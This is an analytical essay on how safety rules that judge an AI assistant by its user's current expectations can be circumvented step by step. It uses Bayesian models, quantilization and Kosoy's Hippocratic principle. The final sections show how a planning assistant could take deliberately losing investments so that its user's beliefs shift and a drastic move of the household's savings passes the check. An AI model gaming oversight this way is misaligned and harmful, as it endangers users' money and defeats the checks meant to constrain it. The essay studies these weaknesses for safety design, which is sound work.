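# Path dependence when an AI assistant is judged by what its user currently expects

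## Judging an assistant by what its user expects

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and carries out tasks for a person, such as booking a restaurant or paying a bill. The person seldom spells out every action the task will need. One proposal for keeping such an assistant safe is to allow it only actions that would not surprise its user. But users learn what to expect from an assistant by watching it, so each action changes the expectations by which they judge the next. The actions it may take in June therefore depend on what it did between January and May. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that where a process ends up depends on the route it took and not only on where it began.

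*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and execute actions on the user's behalf "in line with the user's expectations". Gabriel and colleagues intend this as a requirement beyond following instructions. In their view, the assistant should avoid surprising the user, so it has to track how likely the user thinks it is to adopt each strategy and avoid the unlikely ones. If an unexpected approach looks better, it should check with the user first. Because the definition describes an assistant's function, one that sends an email its user would never have expected is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. Gabriel and colleagues add that the interests of developers and society also matter.

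### Why expectations and not values

People cannot simply write down their values for an assistant to act on, though that would be a more direct approach. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat a person's values as an implicit function that scores whole courses of events. They explain that asking the person for the scores does not work, because the person may see only part of what happened. Even with a full view, they may lack the competence to judge it (whether a long proof is correct, for instance), or may not have enough access to what they care about to put a number on it. People can also approve of something by mistake. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré discuss, people watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand because they thought it was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball.

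Mistaken beliefs can spoil the feedback and, worse, leave a person with no acceptable way to specify the behaviour they want. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor who has the switches the wrong way round. The supervisor steers the agent through a reward function, a numerical score that the agent tries to maximise. In this set-up, rewards attach to actions and the agent can't act after reaching an end state, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. Every reward function that the supervisor would accept as correct therefore sends the agent to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan turn the example into a theorem: in some cases, no reward function both satisfies the human and produces the behaviour the human wanted.

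The supervisor's expectation that the agent will reach one state and avoid the other still applies to the real switches, even though the supervisor's picture of them is mistaken. Mechergui and Sreedharan write each expectation as a set of states, a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than", and a number between 0 and 1, which together limit how often the agent visits those states. For example, "never go there" uses the relation "equal to" and the number zero. A way of acting is expectation-aligned if it meets every such limit in the world as it really is.

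To expect something can mean to require it or to predict it. A landlord may require the rent on the first of the month but predict, knowing the tenant, that it will arrive on the tenth. Mechergui and Sreedharan use "expectations" to mean requirements. The credences that Gabriel and colleagues want an assistant to track are predictions, and a rule about surprise relies on predictions too. Such a rule is easier to apply, since a user who could never state their values can usually still tell when something odd has happened. It is also weaker, because users aren't surprised by bad conduct they predicted, so surprise can warn of harm but can't measure it.

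Developers have reason to want a warning sign of this kind. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the intended character of its assistant Claude, gives safety priority because "we worry that our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail". It also holds unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones, just as a financial advisor who spontaneously moves a client's funds into bad investments is more culpable than one who does so on instruction. Yet assistants cannot avoid unrequested actions altogether. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that a model acting as an agent has to fill in the details of underspecified instructions itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The user's expectations are often the assistant's only guide to those details.

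### A model of the user

Turning the idea into a rule requires a model of what the user believes. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) provide the main parts of such a model in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. They describe an observer who holds several hypotheses about an agent and revises them after seeing what the agent does.

Let each hypothesis be a strategy, a full rule for how the assistant behaves. In a situation $x$, strategy $s$ gives each possible action $a$ a probability $s(a \mid x)$. The user does not know which strategy the assistant follows, and so gives each one a credence, $w_0(s)$, with all the credences adding up to 1. These are the user's original beliefs (the prior, in statistics). Write $w_t(s)$ for the credences after $t$ actions, the user's current beliefs or posterior. The predictive probability of the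 next action is then

$$P_t(a \mid x) = \sum_s w_t(s)\, s(a \mid x).$$

In words: take the chance that each strategy gives the action, and average these chances by how far the user believes in each strategy.

Suppose the assistant now takes action $a_t$ in situation $x_t$. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, sets the new credences:

$$w_{t+1}(s) = w_t(s)\,\frac{s(a_t \mid x_t)}{P_t(a_t \mid x_t)}.$$

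The user's credence in a strategy rises if the strategy gave the action a higher chance than the user did overall, and falls if it gave a lower one.

The last quantity is surprisal, which turns a low probability into a large number:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log P_t(a_t \mid x_t).$$

The less the user expected the action, the higher its surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, an action with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of a sequence of actions is the sum of the surprisals at each step, because probabilities multiply along the sequence.

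Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of a floor manager who watches an office robot and thinks it is there to deliver either coffee or mail. Suppose, for illustration, that the manager finds the two equally likely and believes that a coffee robot turns left at a junction with probability 0.9 and a mail robot with probability 0.3. The predictive probability of a left turn is then 0.6, and its surprisal is about 0.74 bits. After the robot turns left, the manager's credence in the coffee strategy rises to 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. If the robot later meets a similar junction, with the same chances under each strategy, the predictive probability of a left turn is 0.75 and its surprisal is about 0.42 bits, so the same action is less surprising because the robot has already done it once.

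The model needs a probability for each action under each strategy. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest a common choice, in which the probability of a course of action with cost $C$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta C}$. A large $\beta$ describes an agent that almost always takes the lowest-cost course, and $\beta = 0$ describes one that acts at random. Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of zero, so if the user had not thought of the right strategy, her credence in it would stay at zero whatever the assistant did. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add a catch-all hypothesis, "the agent is none of the things I had in mind", which starts with a low credence and spreads its probability evenly over every possible behaviour. When the agent does something that all the named hypotheses make very unlikely, the user's credence in the catch-all rises. They also assume that the user does not suspect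 the agent of shaping its behaviour to suit her beliefs, which avoids an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs.

The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian reasoner. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that for such a reasoner, it makes no difference whether independent pieces of evidence arrive one by one or all together. Real users depart from this ideal, but it is the natural place to start because any problem that arises for an ideal reasoner does not come from human error.

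### The step test and its variants

Any rule that permits or forbids an action according to how far it departs from what the user expects is an expectation-relative criterion. The step test is the simplest. It applies to each action separately, against the user's current beliefs: in situation $x_t$ the assistant may take action $a$ if and only if

$$P_t(a \mid x_t) \ge \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold that the designer picks in advance. In words: the assistant may do anything to which the user, as things stand, gives at least a chance of $\varepsilon$.

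The rule depends on what counts as one action. "Pays the electricity bill" may have a probability near 1, while "pays the electricity bill at 9.04 on Tuesday" has a tiny one. If actions were described in enough detail, the rule would forbid everything the assistant does, so the designer has to describe them at the level of detail the user cares about. The assistant also needs to know the user's credences. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can model human beliefs precisely, so a working version of the test would have to use an estimate.

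Other criteria use other definitions of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) puts 18 of them into one mathematical framework. Some differ only in scale. For example, a cap on surprisal is equivalent to the step test, since a probability is at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when its surprisal is at most $-\log \varepsilon$.

A cap on how far an action shifts the user's beliefs is a different rule. It relies on what researchers call Bayesian surprise, which in the version of Modirshanechi and colleagues is

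$$D(w_t \,\|\, w_{t+1}) = \sum_s w_t(s) \log \frac{w_t(s)}{w_{t+1}(s)}.$$

This is a KL divergence, the average extra surprisal for someone who expects one distribution when outcomes come from another. Here the two distributions are the user's credences before and after the action, so the formula measures how far the action moved them. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) gives the formula with the two distributions swapped. The order matters because an action that completely rules out one of the user's strategies makes the version above infinite but leaves the swapped version finite. Any cap on the version above would therefore forbid the assistant from ever refuting a hypothesis that its user holds.

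Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can rank actions differently. When an assistant picks one of a thousand equally suitable reference numbers for a bank transfer, its choice has a probability of one in a thousand, but the user learns nothing from it if the choice would be equally random under every strategy. Now suppose the user is evenly split between a strategy that always takes some action and one that never does. The action has a probability of one half, far higher than the reference number's, yet seeing it tells the user which of the two strategies the assistant follows.

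Researchers in robotics often use a distance instead. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) imagine a robot waiter whose customers expect it to take a direct route that it cannot take. They score its actual route by its distance from the nearest plan the customers expect, and a criterion based on this score would forbid routes that score too high. Surprisal depends on how improbable an action was, Bayesian surprise on how much it changed the user's mind, and distance on how much it differs from the expected plan. Distance ignores how many better options the robot passed over. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that two routes can be equally far from what an observer expects and still differ in probability, because in one case there were many closer routes to choose from.

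### A household's money

Assistants have begun to work with their users' finances. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Claude can analyse up to two years of a subscriber's transactions but cannot move or invest money. Google's Gemini can now connect to bank accounts to analyse spending but not to make purchases, according to Bonk (2026) in *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts*.

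Suppose a household grants the permission that these services withhold, so its assistant pays the bills and may move whatever money is left over. The user thinks the assistant follows one of two strategies. A cautious assistant keeps the family's savings safe and occasionally puts a modest sum into something riskier. A bold one does this often and eventually puts most of the savings at risk. The user assigns a 1% probability to the assistant being bold. An action that only a bold assistant would take therefore initially has a predictive probability of at most 1%, so a step test with a threshold above 1% forbids it.

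A modest risky investment can pass the test, because cautious assistants make them too. But a bold assistant is more likely to make one, so when the user sees it, Bayes' rule shifts some of their credence from the cautious strategy to the bold one. The user then assigns a higher probability to further risky actions, including those that failed the test the day before.

Work on expected behaviour has mostly set this effect aside. Most of the interactions in the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) concern a single task, and Sreedharan and colleagues restrict their measures to one-off encounters, noting that surprise needs more careful treatment in long-term interaction. Kulkarni and colleagues model repetition by assuming that customers mind the waiter's odd route less each time they see it. With a discount of 10% per visit, ten visits count as about six and a half times the surprise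 of one. For a Bayesian user, this decline follows from updating, without a separate assumption, whenever the strategies that better predicted an action also make its repetition more likely.

Some of this movement is welcome. Gabriel and colleagues expect the norms for an assistant to change as the user comes to understand what it can do, and a household that could never get used to anything new would get little use from an assistant. But the step test cannot distinguish a user who has become better informed from one who has grown used to risk through a series of small steps. It compares each action with the user's current beliefs, which the assistant's earlier actions have helped to form, so those actions also change the standard for later ones.

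## How a step-by-step test admits what the user first ruled out

The user gives a credence of 0.99 to the cautious strategy and 0.01 to the bold one. Suppose the assistant faces two kinds of decision. In the first, it can put a modest spare sum into something risky or leave it in the savings account. The risky choice is the borderline act, which a cautious assistant takes with probability 0.1 and a bold one with probability 0.9. In the second, it can move most of the family's savings into a single speculative fund. A cautious assistant never takes this drastic act, while a bold one takes it with probability 0.9. The step test has a threshold of 0.1.

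### The case in numbers

At the start, the predictive probability of the drastic act is

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009,$$

which is far too low to pass. For the borderline act it is

$$0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.108,$$

which is just enough. Once the assistant has taken the borderline act, Bayes' rule raises the user's credence in the bold strategy to 0.009/0.108, or 0.083. The drastic act now stands at 0.083 × 0.9 = 0.075. That is more than eight times its original figure, but it still fails.

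The next time there is money to spare, the borderline act has a probability of 0.167, so it passes the test more easily than before. After the user sees it, their credence in the bold strategy rises to 0.075/0.167, or 0.45. The drastic act, putting most of the savings into the fund, then has a probability of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. This is about four times the threshold, so the test now allows it.

| Borderline acts so far | Credence in bold | Borderline act | Drastic act |
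|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.108, passes | 0.009, fails |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167, passes | 0.075, fails |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.46, passes | 0.405, passes |

Suppose that of 10,000 such households, 9,900 have a cautious assistant and 100 have a bold one. About 99 of the cautious assistants and 81 of the bold ones will take two borderline acts in a row. A user who has just seen two such acts is therefore right to think the chances are nearly even that their assistant is bold. This gives the user reason to worry about the assistant, but they still don't want their savings in a speculative fund. The step test allows the drastic act because the user now suspects the assistant might do it.

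The example uses a threshold of 0.1 for convenience, but the effect doesn't depend on that value. With a threshold of 0.11, the first borderline act would fail the test and the sequence would never start, but the assistant could never make an investment that even cautious assistants make one time in ten. With a threshold of 0.05, the drastic act would pass after a single borderline act.

A user who starts out trusting the assistant more gets only a little more protection. The borderline act has a predictive probability of $0.1 + 0.8w$, where $w$ is the user's credence that the assistant follows the bold strategy. This is never below 0.1, so the act always passes. Each borderline act also multiplies the odds that the assistant is bold by nine. If the user had started with a credence of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the drastic act would have passed after six borderline acts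 instead of two.

### The same acts in another order

The user initially gives a probability of 0.01 that the assistant is bold rather than cautious. A bold assistant does two borderline acts and a drastic one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, and a cautious one never does all three. The user's initial probability of seeing all three acts is therefore 0.01 × 0.729, or 0.00729. It is the same whichever act comes first, but the probabilities at each step depend heavily on the order.

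| Order | First act | Second act | Third act | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, borderline, drastic | 0.108 | 0.167 | 0.405 | 0.00729 |
| Borderline, drastic, borderline | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.9 | 0.00729 |
| Drastic, borderline, borderline | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00729 |

Only the first order passes the test at every step. The second order fails at its second act and the third order fails at its first, although all three would leave the family's money in the same places.

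This happens because the step test limits the surprisal of each step but not the total. Both orders total 7.1 bits, and a threshold of 0.1 allows up to 3.3 bits per step. With the drastic act first, the first step alone has 6.8 bits, which is above the limit. With the drastic act last, the steps have 3.2, 2.6 and 1.3 bits, all below it.

### What a floor on each step guarantees

The products in the table agree because of a general fact about Bayesian updating, the chain rule of probability. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives for every strategy $s$

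$$w_{t+1}(s)\,P_t(a_t \mid x_t) = w_t(s)\,s(a_t \mid x_t).$$

Apply this at each of $T$ steps, starting from the original beliefs. The intermediate credences drop out, leaving

$$w_T(s)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P_t(a_t \mid x_t) = w_0(s)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} s(a_t \mid x_t).$$

Now add up both sides over all strategies. The final credences sum to 1, so

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P_t(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_s w_0(s)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} s(a_t \mid x_t).$$

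The left side is the product of the probabilities that the user gave each action just before it happened. The right side is the probability that the user would have given the whole path at the outset, taking the situations as they came. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use the same identity in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* for a Bayesian predictor that learns to imitate trusted people.

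If every action passes the step test, each factor on the left is at least $\varepsilon$, so the original probability of the whole path is at least $\varepsilon^T$. The test guarantees no higher minimum. With a threshold of 0.1, this minimum is one in a thousand after three steps and one in ten billion after ten.

The same inequality gives the least number of steps in which an assistant can reach an unlikely outcome. Suppose the user originally gave the outcome a probability $p$. Any path that leads to it is at most as probable as the outcome itself, so a path of $T$ permitted steps can reach it only if $\varepsilon^T \le p$. Taking logarithms,

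$$T \ge \frac{\log(1/p)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

For the drastic act, $p$ is 0.009 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the right-hand side is 2.05 and the assistant needs at least three steps. Three is exactly what it took. No cleverer choice of first act could have got the drastic act through on the second step, because two permitted steps always have a joint probability of at least 0.01. (Using the probability of the exact path, 0.00729, gives 2.14 and again three steps.)

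| Original probability of the outcome | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10 steps | 3 steps | 2 steps |
| One in a million | 20 steps | 6 steps | 3 steps |
| One in a billion | 30 steps | 9 steps | 5 steps |

At a threshold of 0.1, making an outcome a thousand times less likely raises the minimum number of steps by only three. A designer could raise the threshold, but above 0.5 at most one action can pass in any situation, and sometimes none will.

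The minimum does not determine whether a permitted path exists, because the assistant also needs stepping stones, meaning acts that already pass the test and that a bold assistant takes more often than a cautious one. If the household's two strategies differed only over the drastic act, nothing else the assistant did would shift the user's credence, and the drastic act would stay at 0.009. Even with good stepping stones, Bayes' rule implies that a permitted action multiplies the credence in any strategy by at most $1/\varepsilon$, here ten. The two borderline acts multiplied the credence in boldness by 8.3 and 5.4.

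A limit on average surprise per step would have a similar weakness, since the average can stay small while the total grows. Cohen and colleagues point out that when a model predicts one step at a time, its lifetime KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. They advise developers to think about the total. In experiments with a language model, they lengthened the conversations while holding the total divergence fixed, so the divergence per token (a word or part of a word) fell. The model's behaviour still departed from the original at least as much as before.

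### Long paths are always improbable

A defender of the step test could object that a probability as low as $\varepsilon^T$ doesn't show that a path is bad, because every long path is improbable, including the innocent ones. Suppose an assistant pays thirty bills and picks one of ten equally suitable moments for each. The exact sequence of moments had an original probability of $10^{-30}$, but the user has no reason to mind it. A rule that set a fixed minimum probability for exact sequences would eventually forbid any assistant from acting.

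The objection is correct about exact sequences, but there are two better things to compare. One is outcomes, each of which groups all the paths that differ only in ways the user doesn't care about. All $10^{30}$ payment schedules belong to the outcome "the bills were paid on time", which the user thought nearly certain. The outcome in which most of the savings end up in the speculative fund at the third decision had a probability of 0.009, no matter how much detail anyone uses to describe the payments along the way.

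The other comparison divides a path's probability under the bold strategy by its probability under the cautious one. If both strategies choose payment times at random, the times contribute a factor of 1 to this ratio, however many bills there are. Two borderline acts have a probability of 0.81 under the bold strategy and 0.01 under the cautious one, a ratio of 81. When the drastic act follows, the path's probability under the cautious strategy is 0.

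To compare outcomes, someone has to decide which differences matter, just as the designer of a step test has to decide what counts as one action. To compare strategies, someone has to list them. But either comparison distinguishes a long history of routine bill payments from a short series of steps towards the speculative fund, which the raw probability of the path can't do.

### When order makes no difference

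A whole-path test judges the entire sequence of actions against the user's original beliefs. Applied to outcomes with a floor of 0.1, it would rule out the drastic act at 0.009, whatever came before it. Order doesn't matter when the occasions are exchangeable, meaning that rearranging them leaves their joint probability the same. The household's decisions are exchangeable because each strategy gives an act the same chance every time the occasion for it arises.

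The two orders would not be equally probable if the user thought that bold assistants work up to large risks. Suppose the user expects a bold assistant to take the drastic act with probability 0.1 at first, and with probability 0.9 only after two borderline acts. The path with the drastic act last still has an original probability of 0.00729, but the path with it first now has 0.00081. A whole-path test with a floor between these figures would admit the first path and reject the second. The difference would come from what the user believed about bold assistants from the start, and nothing the assistant did could have changed that standard.

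Order also makes no difference to a user who never updates. With credences fixed at 0.99 and 0.01, the borderline act always has a probability of 0.108 and the drastic act always has 0.009, so the drastic act never passes. But any number of borderline acts will pass. Twenty in a row could gradually put a large part of the savings at risk, and the step test would allow each one, even though the user's original beliefs gave the whole run a probability of about 0.0012. Holding the user's beliefs fixed therefore removes path dependence, but the step test still assesses each act separately.

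### Sampling from the best fraction

The step test sets a minimum probability for an action. Designers can instead limit how much more probable an action becomes than it was under some trusted pattern of behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed this idea, called quantilization, in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the best fraction, such as the top 10%. A system that always took the top-ranked action might choose a strange shortcut that scores well but does damage. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose that shortcut if people would rarely take it.

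Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property on which this depends. If $D(a)$ is the baseline probability of action $a$, and the quantilizer samples from the best fraction $q$, then its probability of choosing $a$ is at most

$$\frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

The actions in the best fraction have a total baseline probability of $q$. The quantilizer multiplies their probabilities by $1/q$ so that they add up to 1, and gives every other action a probability of zero. The same factor limits expected harm, so sampling from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much expected harm as following the baseline. If the baseline were the user's original expectations, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would take the drastic act with a probability of at most 0.09.

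To extend this from a single choice to an assistant that acts many times, the designer can treat a complete course of behaviour as the thing chosen, and sample once from the best fraction of courses. Carey does something close to this in three simulated tasks, including a pinball game and a hopping robot, by treating each complete policy as one action. He compares quantilizers, which imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, with systems that imitate all the demonstrations and systems trained to maximise a flawed score. The maximisers exploited the flaw in every task and did worse than the quantilizers by the true measure. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

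Suppose that the assistant instead draws afresh at every step. Each draw can multiply the probability of an action by $1/q$, so $T$ draws can multiply the probability of a path by up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^T.$$

As an example of this worst case, suppose an outcome requires six particular choices in a row, each with a baseline probability of 0.1, so that its baseline probability is one in a million. Suppose also that the assistant ranks actions by how far they lead towards that outcome, and that $q$ is 0.1. If the assistant samples once from whole paths, the outcome's probability is at most one in a hundred thousand. If it samples at each step, the required choice is the only action in the best tenth, so the assistant makes that choice all six times and reaches the outcome with certainty. Each choice would also have passed a step test with a threshold of 0.1.

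MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A designer could restore the original guarantee by sampling from a larger fraction, $q^{1/T}$, at each step. With six steps and an overall factor of ten, the assistant would sample from the best 68% of actions each time. With a hundred steps, it would sample from the best 98%, which leaves hardly any room to improve on the baseline at each step.

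Language models produce text one token at a time, so they show how much the difference can matter. To improve the text, many systems discard the less likely tokens at each step and rescale the probabilities of the rest. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compares this with a method that discards the same strings but rescales only once, over whole texts. The KL divergence between the two resulting distributions is at most $T\log(1/c)$, where $T$ is the maximum length and $c$ is the smallest share of probability kept at any step. This bound is proportional to length, as is the logarithm of $(1/q)^T$.

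A related method, best-of-n sampling, draws $n$ complete answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence between the distribution of kept answers and the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 nats (natural-log units) for $n = 16$. Researchers had widely used this expression as the exact value, but it can be far above the true divergence. When a model has only two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, however large $n$ becomes.

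When a system picks the best of $n$ candidates for each block of text, the bound applies to every pick, so the total grows with the number of blocks. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an upper bound of 27.7 nats for picking the best of 16 candidates at every block of 16 tokens. An average shift of 1.8 nats corresponds to making the chosen text about six times as likely as before, and 27.7 nats to making it about a trillion times as likely. These are upper bounds, and the actual shift may be much smaller. Repeated small selections can have a large effect, which is why people use them and also why they are hard to contain. As the number of candidates per block rose from 2 to 16, the system's score on whichever objective it served worst rose from 0.68 to 1.27.

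### The Hippocratic principle

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a rule in March 2021 that relies on repeated small selections and is meant to be safe all the same. Her Hippocratic principle requires that an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them alone. In simplified notation,

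$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\max\left(0,\; V_u^{\text{alone}} - V_u^{\text{assisted}}\right)\right] \le \delta.$$

Here $u$ ranges over the ways the world might be, and the two values are what the user could expect in that world without and with the AI's intervention. The AI has to satisfy the condition at every time someone might measure the result. Because the formula counts only shortfalls, an AI can't offset a shortfall in one possible world with a gain in another.

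Kosoy also outlined a protocol to meet the requirement. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* illustrates it with a user and an AI sharing a keyboard. At each step the AI either acts or leaves the next action to the user. The user keeps forecasting the chance that they will have succeeded or failed within an hour, a day or a month if they carry on without further help. By watching, the AI learns what the user tends to do and which actions lead to better forecasts. It then carries out a short manoeuvre chosen by quantilizing, with the user's own behaviour as the baseline and the possibilities ranked by the forecast the user will give at the end.

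The manoeuvres are short because people who face a hard task often expect to fail eventually but seldom expect to fail soon. Kosoy counts any manipulation of the user or tampering with the forecast as failure. Suppose the user, working alone, has a 0.1% chance of failing within the next hour. The chance of manipulation in that hour is at most 0.1% under the baseline, and at most 1% if the AI samples from the best tenth. If the forecast improves, the improvement is therefore probably real, and the AI can begin another manoeuvre. Kosoy later called this first version of the argument not entirely right and pointed to a better one.

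A commenter gave an example of why quantilizing repeatedly gives much worse guarantees than quantilizing once over the whole game. Suppose a powerful AI strongly favors a state that people would find appalling, such as one in which the stars have been turned off. It would judge each small action by how well it leads to that state. Since it can foresee consequences better than people can, it could reach that state through actions that each look acceptable.

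Kosoy replied that in each manoeuvre the AI aims only at the user's evaluation when that manoeuvre ends, then starts again with a new forecast. It does not plan a series of small deviations towards a distant goal. The commenter accepted the correction but remarked that it puts a lot of weight on the user's estimates. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* raises the same worry about repeated quantilization, and credits Kosoy with the answer that her scheme relies on the human to judge expected utility.

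The reply is a good one, as the household example shows. The step test forbids the drastic act when its probability is 0.009 but permits it when the probability rises to 0.405. In Kosoy's protocol, the same change in belief tightens the restriction, because a user who dreaded the drastic act would report a 40% chance of imminent failure, and the AI could no longer promise that a manoeuvre was safe. If every manoeuvre carries at most a 1% chance of manipulation, twenty of them carry at most 20%, because the chances add. That is a lot of risk, but it accumulates far more slowly than a factor of ten compounded over twenty steps.

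Checking each step can therefore be stricter than checking only finished results. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), a language model must keep the expected safety score of its finished text above a set level at every step, whatever it has written so far. This is stricter than requiring the same average score over finished texts. A model could meet the average by balancing some unsafe texts against very safe ones, but not if it must meet the standard from every partial text it might have produced. The household's step test lacks this protection because it checks only whether the user expected an action, not what the action leads to.

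The outcome then depends on how well the user can evaluate the results. Kosoy gives the example of chess, where the AI would repeatedly steer towards positions that the user recognises as good but could have reached alone only with luck. Over a whole game, the AI would play far better than the user, though worse than an unconstrained program. The commenter had doubted that people can judge positions well enough for this, because computers play so much better that, even when both would approve a move, people may often do so for the wrong reasons. Kosoy answered that users can sometimes trust a move because they know how the AI found it. If it came from an exhaustive search, it is a good move even if the user can't see why. No comparable search can establish that a speculative fund is a good investment. If two lucky investments have persuaded the household's user that such funds are safe, the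 user will no longer count the drastic act as a failure, and their forecast will not identify it as one.

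## What an optimizing assistant gains from the user's updating

In the household example, the drastic act passed the step test after just two borderline acts in a row. How likely an assistant is to produce such a run depends on how it chooses its actions.

Suppose the assistant really is cautious. It makes the borderline investment one time in ten, when the investment looks good, and otherwise leaves the money in savings. Each act of restraint undoes the effect of one borderline act on the user's beliefs, since a cautious assistant holds back with probability 0.9 and a bold one with probability 0.1. The drastic act therefore passes only once borderline acts outnumber acts of restraint by two. The chance that this ever happens is $(0.1/0.9)^2$, or one in 81. Such drift is accidental, because the assistant chose each action for other reasons.

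An assistant that plans ahead can bring about the same run on purpose, even when the investments are bad. Suppose that, by the assistant's scoring, leaving the money in savings scores zero, a borderline investment loses one point and the drastic act gains ten. An assistant that considers only the current decision will leave the money in savings. One that adds up its points over three decisions will make two losing investments first, because they change the user's beliefs enough to allow the drastic act, and it will finish eight points ahead. It would still finish one point ahead if it counted each later decision at half the value of the one before (−1, −0.5 and +2.5).

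### The price of becoming expected

The price has a ceiling, which follows from the chain rule. The original probability of a path is a sum over strategies, in which each strategy contributes its credence times the probability it gives the path. None of these contributions is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. If the assistant follows a strategy $s$ to which the user originally gave credence $w$, then

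$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P_t(a_t \mid x_t) \;\ge\; w \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} s(a_t \mid x_t).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} -\log P_t(a_t \mid x_t) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} -\log s(a_t \mid x_t) \;+\; \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

The user's total surprisal is at most $\log(1/w)$ more than that of someone who knew the assistant's strategy from the start, where $w$ is the user's initial credence in that strategy. This limit does not grow with the number of steps $T$. For a credence of 0.01, it is 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits.

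The household's bold assistant causes exactly this much extra surprise. Someone who knew it was bold would have given each of its three acts a probability of 0.9. Compared with that person, the user has 3.06 more bits of surprise at the first borderline act, 2.43 at the second and 1.15 at the drastic act. These add up to 6.64 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 100. By then the user is certain that the assistant is bold, because a cautious one would never have taken the drastic act. The bold strategy's later acts can't surprise the user more than they would surprise someone who had known all along, so the user would give a second drastic act a probability of 0.9.

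Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, derives the averaged form of this bound, in which the expected sum of the KL divergences at each step is at most $\ln(1/w)$. He also turns it into a limit on how often a Bayesian predictor can be badly wrong. The expected number of occasions on which its probability for an outcome is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

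$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

With a credence of 0.01 and an error of one half, the bound is about 18 occasions over the assistant's lifetime. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the bound is zero if the predictor knows the true strategy from the outset. The bound grows as the original credence shrinks, but stays finite as long as that credence is above zero.

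An assistant that can choose which strategy to follow therefore faces something like an initial penalty for adopting one the user doesn't find credible. The penalty rises slowly, by only 6.9 nats for a strategy the user finds a thousand times less credible. The assistant may continue to benefit from having the strategy permitted for as long as it runs, so the further ahead it plans, the less credible a strategy can be and still be worth adopting. Under the step test, it has to incur the penalty in stages, by moving through suitable intermediate strategies.

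Economists use the same arithmetic to study reputation. In their standard model, a long-lived player, such as a shop, meets a series of short-lived players, such as customers who each visit once. The customers assign a small probability to the shop being a "commitment type" that always acts in one way, for instance by always selling good fish. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, brought entropy methods to this model. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) explains that these methods cap the expected total KL divergence between what customers predict and what the commitment type would produce, with a cap that depends on the type's prior probability. If an ordinary shop imitates the type, then on average only a limited number of customers will fail to respond as they would to the type itself. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016)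 describes the same result in terms of surprise, saying that a player who imitates the type forever can surprise Bayesian customers at most finitely many times.

Whether the imitation is profitable depends on how patient the shop is. Suppose it costs the shop all its earnings from its first ten customers. If the shop values each sale at 90% of the one before, those ten sales make up 65% of the total value of its future sales. At 99.9%, they make up 1%. The usual argument relies on customers knowing the whole history, but *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves by other means that, in one natural class of games, a patient player can secure the same payoff against observers with arbitrarily short memories.

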